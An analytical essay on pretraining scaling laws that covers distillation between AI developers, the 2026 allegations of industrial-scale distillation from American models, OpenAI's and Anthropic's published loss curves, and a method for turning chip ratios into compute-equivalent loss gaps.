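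In a common case between the last two rows, the teacher already exists, so the student's developer spends no compute training it but does have to run it. The total is then 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP, more than the compute-equivalent, so distillation saves no compute. A smaller, overtrained teacher avoids this problem. By the law for ordinary pretraining, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 0.9 trillion tokens would have the same loss as the larger teacher, and running it would take only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The total would be 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than the compute-equivalent.

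The running example is a rough guide to larger models. If the follower, with 74 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, could learn from the full probabilities of the leader's 240-billion-parameter model, its loss under the law would be about 0.03 nats lower than with ordinary pretraining. That is equivalent to 1.8 times as much compute, and would cut the leader's tenfold advantage to between five- and sixfold. The law's error of up to 1% is more than half the size of this gain, even before allowing for the long extrapolation. Running the leader's model over 1.4 trillion tokens would also take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than the follower's entire training budget. The follower would gain only if the leader ran the model for it, and no closed leader offers to do so.

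### Distillation in released models

Developers mostly distill their own models. According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation during pretraining produced models with better loss and benchmark results than ordinary training did in Google's Gemma and Gemini families, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM, although one 2024 study found the opposite. They add that none of these developers has reported how it chose its teacher's size with total compute in mind. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of its larger ones, which it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

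Companies also distill from each other's models openly. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its model Inkling independently but started its fine-tuning with text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The essay notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A leader can therefore benefit from a follower's work too, though less if the follower's model is weaker.

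Distillation uses a modest amount of text compared with pretraining. Interconnects mentions that the open model Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, which could come from a stronger model in this way, and that a dataset ten times larger would be very reasonable. Olmo 3's developers used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic text for the model. A developer short of chips can buy this computation through an API instead. If the teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing 400 billion tokens takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP on somebody else's chips, equal to 13% of the follower's training budget in the running example.

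### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to collect its models' outputs, as Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic published more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven developers, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a far larger figure for Alibaba. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to estimate the size of the February campaigns, and the last column of the table applies that assumption to each developer:

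| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Written-out reasoning | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

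In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from other models. The dispute over how to count compute thus extends to training cost.

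The advisory's dates don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so the last two could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests much shorter exchanges than Interconnects assumed. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the amounts in the table are at least ten times too high.

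DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government later warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A Reuters review in November found Chinese developers using American models' outputs to train smaller systems, but News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) says nobody knows how common the practice is or how much it matters.

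### How much did the accused developers gain?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation helps a follower. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic asserts that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on American models, but its evidence is about traffic. A count of exchanges shows how much text a developer collected, not how well the student model would have performed without it.

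Independent writers disagree about the size of the gain. Interconnects thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the hundreds of billions of tokens it estimates for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model after pretraining. It still doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' results, partly because outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect oversold. Its author regards frontier outputs as an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but expects Chinese developers would not be badly hampered without them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think distillation plausibly has a significant influence on Chinese models. They single it out among the ways these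 models benefit from American ones, partly because it is relatively fixable.

The agencies allege that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 reports that the two models were released 37 days apart. Moonshot can hardly have collected the data, used it in pretraining and finished the model in that time, so Claude's outputs almost certainly went into training after pretraining. They may have improved Kimi K3's answers a good deal, but they would not have changed its pretraining loss.

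For earlier models, too, the amount of Claude output was probably too small to affect pretraining much. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the high estimate of what it collected from Claude, 85 billion tokens, is about half a percent of that. Alibaba is the possible exception. If the figure of 151 million exchanges is right and the exchanges were long, it collected up to a tenth as many tokens as it used to pretrain Qwen3, which is enough to affect pretraining if it used them there.

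### Does sampled text lower the loss?

The law of Busbridge and colleagues has little bearing on sampled text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such laws cover distillation during pretraining on reference text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for regularities in how much ability passes to the student this way, and how fast. Because different training objectives move the student at different rates for the same compute, the paper compares them at equal distances from the student's starting point. Those comparisons therefore can't be converted into compute-equivalents.

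Two side experiments by Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a student does much worse when it sees less than the full list. Keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens out of about 32,000 raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats, enough to cancel the 0.10-nat gain in the worked example. Mixing in ordinary next-token training brought the loss back to within 0.01 nats of full distillation, so a developer with partial information should keep real text in the mixture.

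They also trained students on only the most likely token at each position. These students became overconfident, and longer training made their probabilities fit real text less well. Sampled text is not quite as extreme, because it sometimes contains less likely tokens. But a commercial model's answers are probably more uniform than human writing, and a student that imitates them may also become overconfident.

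A student can improve at one kind of task while its loss elsewhere stays the same or rises. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) measured distilled students' loss separately on mathematics, code and question answering. Question answering improved under both training recipes, while loss on mathematics and code changed by hundredths to tenths of a nat. The effect on question answering reversed when the students saw the same examples many times or when the questions came from other collections. A developer that reported results only from the favourable collection would make the gain look general.

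So a follower can rise in benchmark rankings through distillation while staying on its own compute-to-loss curve. Rankings also depend on which tests are used. 祁瑞峰 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on one version of Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis then added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, came twelfth with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The new tests may measure abilities that are harder to copy from sampled answers, though 祁瑞峰 offers no direct evidence for this.

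### What if the teacher becomes unavailable?

A follower gains from distillation only as long as it has access to new teachers. Anthropic describes tools that recognise suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on new accounts, and work on making its models' outputs less useful for training. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would leave a follower unsure whether its collected text was any good. MiniMax appears to have depended heavily on the newest teacher. When Anthropic released a new model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

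Blocking access completely is difficult, and Interconnects suggests it may be almost impossible while companies sell their best models through APIs. Martindale reports that direct collection may be simple to stop, but that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. ClawBeat adds that some of the accused developers silently passed their own customers' requests on to Claude.

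Even a successful block on distillation might not matter for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback for the developers that have come to rely on it. Independent developers would probably be hurt most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls and the state of China's own chips, among the reasons Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. The forecast doesn't estimate how much of that gap would come from the crackdown alone.

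Reinforcement learning limits how much a follower can gain from a teacher model. Most of the compute goes into generating attempts, and Interconnects stresses that these must come from the model being trained, not from another one. A teacher can still help by grading the attempts, which is what Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude for. But the follower has to generate them on its own chips, so if it has fewer chips, it still faces most of the disadvantage that the chip ratio implies.

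### Can a student surpass its teacher?

If a student model could never surpass its teacher, distillation would narrow a leader's advantage but not reverse it. Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, reports experts' concern that distillation could keep China from reaching the frontier, and a warning from ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, that using it may harm the country. Epoch AI raises a related doubt in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It notes that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with the most compute, and it sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to find new ones much faster.

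A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, answers that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Interconnects recalls an example from within one company, when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. Both claims concern performance on tasks, where a student can add its own reinforcement learning or combine the strengths of several teachers. The agencies, for example, list more than a dozen American models from which Moonshot allegedly took data.

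Some of Busbridge and colleagues' students beat their teachers in pretraining loss, too. Their formula can't reproduce this, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. They describe these cases as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable student learns from a weaker teacher. Kim and colleagues' student that beat a teacher of its own size is another example. But a follower learning from a leader normally has less compute than went into its teacher. The experiments give little reason to expect that distillation alone would take such a follower's loss below the leader's.

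## Do published loss records show developers on one curve?

Plotting two developers' losses against the compute that went into their models would show directly whether the developers share a compute-to-loss curve, but leading developers rarely publish either number. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released their losses without giving the compute for each model.

### The two records

On 22 November, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the independent evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined line segments to the losses. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year. After a breakpoint in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 nats a year, seven times as fast. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model with an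 even lower loss. With so few points, the ratio between the two rates depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR puts it between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his own company's curve. Many of the values appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), together with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number:

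| Developer | Model | Loss on the developer's own test text | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
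| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Some of these losses are so close that the models probably share a base model. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are within 0.002 nats of one another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss. The records therefore seem to cover fewer pretraining runs than models.

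The later points may not be separate runs either. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov infers from the two curves that both companies probably keep training older base models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 trained for longer, not a new model. If so, neighbouring points differ in training tokens but not in parameters, and only some are compute-optimal. The others are overtrained or, early on, perhaps undertrained. A line through such points mixes progress along the frontier curve with movement away from it.

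### Why the two sets of losses can't be compared

Claude 1, from March 2023, has less than half the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, but that isn't evidence that Claude 1 predicts text better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies measure loss on different datasets (OpenAI uses its own code). Their tokenizers presumably differ as well, and their units might too. At four bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 nats per token would be 0.19 nats per byte, so if Anthropic measured loss per byte, converting the units would be enough to give GPT-6.2 Astra a lower loss than every Claude model.

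Percentage changes avoid the problem of units. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 18% a year after it. Anthropic's fell by about 6% a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for the best internal model in November, a rate of about 17% a year. This agrees with METR's view, reported by Techkoll, that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

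Percentages still can't be turned into compute, because that requires subtracting the irreducible loss, which neither company has published. The next table takes two falls in loss of similar size, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2. It shows how much more compute each would have required along a single frontier curve with the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, for different assumptions about the irreducible loss:

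| Irreducible share of the later model's loss | Increase in compute, OpenAI | Increase in compute, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 50% | 6-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 75% | 23-fold | 20-fold |
| 90% | 380-fold | 300-fold |
| 95% | 6,300-fold | 4,900-fold |

The two columns are close only because the losses fell by similar percentages, 16% and 15%. If half of one company's loss is irreducible and 90% of the other's is, the implied increases differ by a factor of 50 or more. In the running example, 95% of the leader's loss is irreducible, but that figure may not apply here because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. Videau and colleagues found that even many training runs may not be enough to determine the irreducible share.

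Measuring both companies' models on the same text would remove much of this difficulty, but not all of it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer can make its measured loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, adding auxiliary training objectives, or leaving the test data in an unfamiliar format. Kaplan worries that developers might do this to stay under an agreed limit. Differences of the same kind, without any intent to evade a limit, would also give two equally good models different measured losses.

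The AECI scores show that a model can be more capable than another with the same or lower loss. OpenAI's o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, and o3 has a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but scores 12 points higher. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning. The two companies' scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

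### What explains OpenAI's break in 2026?

If a developer moved steadily along one frontier curve, its loss would fall more and more slowly. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, if compute grows fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite for pretraining, reducible loss falls by 22% a year, so each annual fall is 22% smaller than the one before. For the fall to become seven times faster, OpenAI must have increased its compute much more quickly, moved to a better curve, or measured something other than a steady improvement in prediction.

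gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that well-known events at OpenAI largely account for the jump and objects that METR should have included them. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then came a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while outside estimates of a company's largest runs are usually three to four months. That left time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research, and use its spare chips for a few larger runs, some perhaps overlapping. gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, not an established fact.

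The shape of the record supports gw. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The whole fall since 2022 averages 0.04 or 0.05 nats a year, only about twice the slow rate. Anthropic's milder break also fits, since METR thinks the companies may differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI is catching up, the fast fall should end once the company has used up its backlog. If its loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate after that, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

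But gw's account combines a better recipe with more compute. Two years of research would move OpenAI to a lower curve, and larger runs would move it along that curve. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, so readers can't separate the two effects. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate them.

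If base models suddenly began to improve much faster, one would expect faster progress on capability tests too, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a break at that time. METR has concentrated on this puzzle. In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use multiple output tokens. Improvement in this skill could raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If OpenAI relied more on this skill before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, its scores could have risen steadily throughout. This is a hypothesis, and METR says its notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

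Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it generally splits the same text into fewer tokens. If it splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss would be about 0.045 nats too high relative to GPT-4's, enough to hide two years of progress at the slow rate. Such an error would make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was. It could exaggerate the acceleration, but it couldn't produce the fall within 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

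The choice of test text could have affected the 2026 results. A developer that trains on a higher share of code will probably lower its loss on code without spending more compute, and training on material that closely resembles its own codebase may lower it further. Gadre and colleagues had a similar problem when one of their models did far better than predicted on text from its own training collection. Losses on books or web pages would show whether OpenAI's improvement extends beyond code.

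Developers can also make the same kind of advance at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) separates results on the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have come later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. These trends concern capability, not loss, but pretraining techniques could spread just as unevenly. Two developers might then share a compute-to-loss curve one year and be on separate curves the next.

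### How far can a better recipe move the curve?

Patel and Han directly measured, at small scale, the gains from changes in public data and model recipes between 2019 and 2025. They trained combinations of the yearly recipes and text collections, with recipes ranging from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from models.

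Patel and Han measured the gains by average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They didn't use loss because, when training data vary, models trained on the collection most like the test text have an advantage. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds to narrow the uncertainty. The choice of test text also biases comparisons between two developers' losses, because no text is equally close to both companies' training data.

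The gain from data probably comes from its quality, not its quantity. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens, which is more than the about 6 billion that a run with 10^19 FLOP needs at 20 tokens per parameter. Later collections used better extraction and filtering, including classifiers trained to predict which documents would improve a model.

Data and model improvements were also largely independent. A linear model that adds the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains in compute efficiency multiply, they come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in compute equals about three and a half years of progress in public recipes. A follower that adopts good data faster could therefore offset much of a leader's advantage in chips, at least at this scale.

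The leader in the running example has 600,000 times as much compute as 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han doubt that the proportions carry over. Besides arguing that large models can cope with text of mixed quality, they note that strict filtering leaves less text, which the developer must then repeat, and that heavy overtraining requires even more repetition. They think the main achievement of model improvements was to make large runs possible. Techniques that keep training stable or save memory matter little at the smaller scale, where models rarely become unstable or run out of memory. For a frontier developer, then, data improvements may be worth less than 12-fold and model improvements more than 3.7-fold.

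### Do gains from recipes grow with compute?

The answer depends on what the new recipe changes in the frontier curve, L = E + K/C^γ. Let the old recipe have constants K₁ and γ₁ and the new one K₂ and γ₂, with the same irreducible loss. To match a model that the new recipe trained with compute C, the old recipe needs more compute by a factor of

(K₁/K₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1).

If the exponents are equal, the second part is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. The gain grows with compute if the new recipe has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

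Small differences in the exponent have a large effect over a long extrapolation. If the new exponent is 1.13 times the old one, the top of the Kempner Institute's typical range for different datasets, a 12-fold gain at 10^19 FLOP would grow to about 72-fold at 10^25 FLOP. If it is 0.88 times the old one, the bottom of that range, the gain would shrink to little more than twofold.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how a company could measure such gains. Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the gain is about 3-fold. But part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To exclude that part, the company would also train a model with the 2026 recipe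 and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the distortion is small. The distortion may matter more between two developers, whose compute can differ tenfold at any one time. If a new technique raises the exponent by 13%, its gain grows by a factor of 1.35 for every tenfold increase in compute. A technique that gives the follower a threefold gain would then give a leader with ten times the compute about a fourfold gain, even if both adopted it on the same day.

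Davidson notes that many writers now treat algorithmic innovations as scale-dependent. He illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. An exponent only 11% higher would produce that growth. Kim and colleagues' data-saving recipes are a counterexample, because their gain stayed roughly constant. Each technique probably has to be tested separately, and small runs can overstate or understate the gain at larger scale.

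### Does any pair of frontier developers share a curve?

No public evidence shows two frontier developers on one compute-to-loss curve. Anthropic's disclosures about its compute suggest, though only weakly, that developers are on different curves. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that amount in a single run.

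The figure is an upper limit, so it doesn't show where any point sits on the compute axis. According to backslashN, it includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining compute is smaller still. Nesov says "most" may leave out the Mythos and Fable models, which have some of the lowest losses. Nesov had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain, and now suspects lower numerical efficiency, fewer parameters and fewer tokens per parameter. Outsiders' estimates of a closed model's compute can evidently be off by a factor of several.

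Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, so a Claude model just under the limit used at most 2.6 times as much. If both models were on one curve, the extra compute would divide the reducible loss by less than 1.2. The Claude models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3.1, which suggests a much better training recipe. Reinforcement learning also contributed, so the difference in capability doesn't show how much pretraining loss improved.

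In the most direct statement on the question, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). If this is right, Anthropic is on a lower curve than they are, and a ratio of training compute would understate how capable its models are relative to theirs. But McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. The company also has a commercial interest in looking efficient, although McCandlish made the remark while supporting a lower regulatory threshold that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

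A proper test needs losses per byte on the same varied text, along with each run's parameter count, training tokens, unique tokens and pretraining compute. It also needs runs at several scales, because two different curves can cross at one point. Closed developers could let an independent evaluator make the measurements without publishing their models.

Researchers could start with open-weight models now. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated base-model perplexity on code, web text and miscellaneous pretraining data, and found that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, whichever text is used. The study relates loss to capability rather than compute, but many open developers publish parameter and token counts. Anyone could therefore convert such losses to a per-byte scale and plot them against training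 compute, estimated as 6ND, using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

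## How should a chip ratio be corrected before it is read as a loss gap?

Turning a ratio of chips into a gap in loss takes two conversions, from chips to training compute and from training compute to loss. Reading the gap off a single curve skips the first and oversimplifies the second. A fuller calculation has five steps:

1. Turn each developer's chip budget into compute for its final pretraining run.
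2. Record the model's parameters, training tokens, unique tokens and any teacher.
3. Calculate the loss from those inputs.
4. Convert the loss to a compute-equivalent.
5. Repeat the calculation over the plausible range of each unknown input.

Where a developer has published N and D, 6ND gives the compute directly and the first step is unnecessary.

### From chips to a training run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five developers were using at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The medians are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. By these medians, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips as Anthropic, but the 90% ranges are wide, at 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 0.84 to 1.72 million for Anthropic.

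Which chips to count is also debatable. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Estimates of a training run should therefore exclude them.

Most of the other chips don't train the released model either. Developers use them to serve users, run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. The table shows how four companies divided their compute spending. OpenAI's R&D share comes from the chip explorer, and the other R&D shares follow from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The share of R&D spending that went to final training runs comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

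| Developer | R&D share of compute spending, 2025 | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Final runs' share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 50% | 9.6% (2024) | 5% |
| Anthropic | 60% | unknown | unknown |
| MiniMax | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |

Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and divides them as OpenAI does. If the follower divides its chips as MiniMax does, the leader has only 2.7 times as much compute for final runs. If the follower divides them as Z.ai does, the leader has 4.1 times as much. To have ten times as much compute for final runs, the leader would need 24 to 37 times as many chips.

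These figures are rough. OpenAI's two shares come from different years, and it put more of its compute into R&D in 2024 than in 2025. MiniMax also makes video models, and without them its final runs account for 12.2% of R&D compute, which raises the 2.7 figure to 5. Denain and Wu had expected followers to use a larger share of their R&D compute for final runs, because a follower can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so they consider the evidence inconclusive. The difference in serving users is larger and easier to explain, because a developer with few customers needs few chips to serve them.

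Final runs perform a larger share of the operations than their share of spending suggests, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Denain and Wu assume that a chip reaches 15% to 35% of its peak speed in pretraining. At 25%, an H100 performs about 2.5 × 10^14 operations a second, and the leader's run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP takes 6.7 million chip-hours. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete that run in about four hours, so the running example is small by current standards.

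The dates of the spending and the models must also match. Denain and Wu pair each period's spending with models released a quarter later. Over a longer delay, the ratio itself changes. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year, so Anthropic's spending rises by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. The share of compute used for R&D changes too. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. That suggests an R&D share above two thirds, up from 60% in 2025.

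Finally, Denain and Wu's figures add up all of a company's released models and include training after pretraining, whereas a loss calculation needs the pretraining compute of a single model. Including later training used to matter less, because pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If reinforcement learning now takes half of the leader's final run and a tenth of the follower's, a tenfold lead in final-run compute is only a 5.6-fold lead in pretraining compute.

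### From inputs to a compute-equivalent

The second step is to make a short record for each model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the record needs both total and active parameters. For a distilled model, it needs to state whether the teacher supplied full probabilities or sampled text, and who paid to run the teacher. If only the compute is known, the analyst has to assume an overtraining factor m, which then fixes N and D.

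The third step puts these inputs into the law. For a model without a teacher, the reducible loss, R, is the size penalty plus the data penalty, with an effective-data or overfitting correction if the developer repeated text. In the fourth step, the frontier curve turns the two reducible losses into a corrected ratio:

corrected ratio = (R of the follower / R of the leader)^5.61.

A follower that overtrains 100-fold with 6 × 10^23 FLOP trains a 7.4-billion-parameter model on 13.6 trillion tokens. Its size penalty of 0.178 nats and data penalty of 0.033 nats add up to a reducible loss of 0.211 nats. The leader uses the optimal split and has a reducible loss of 0.1035 nats. The follower's reducible loss is therefore 2.04 times the leader's, and the corrected ratio is 2.04^5.61, or about 54.

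The same calculation gives the other cases below. In each one the leader has ten times the follower's pretraining compute.

| Case | Leader's reducible loss (nats) | Follower's reducible loss (nats) | Gap (nats) | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the optimal split | 0.104 | 0.156 | 0.053 | 10 |
| Both overtrain 100-fold | 0.140 | 0.211 | 0.071 | 10 |
| Only the follower overtrains 100-fold | 0.104 | 0.211 | 0.107 | 54 |
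| Only the leader overtrains 100-fold | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| Shared text, effective-data formula | 0.105 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 9.3 |
| Shared text, larger overfitting penalty | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.036 | 4.3 |
| Follower distils from the leader | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.037 | 5.6 |

When both developers overtrain by the same factor m, the ratio stays at 10 but the gap in nats grows by a third, because both models have more reducible loss. An analyst who wants the gap in nats therefore needs to know m even when it is the same for both.

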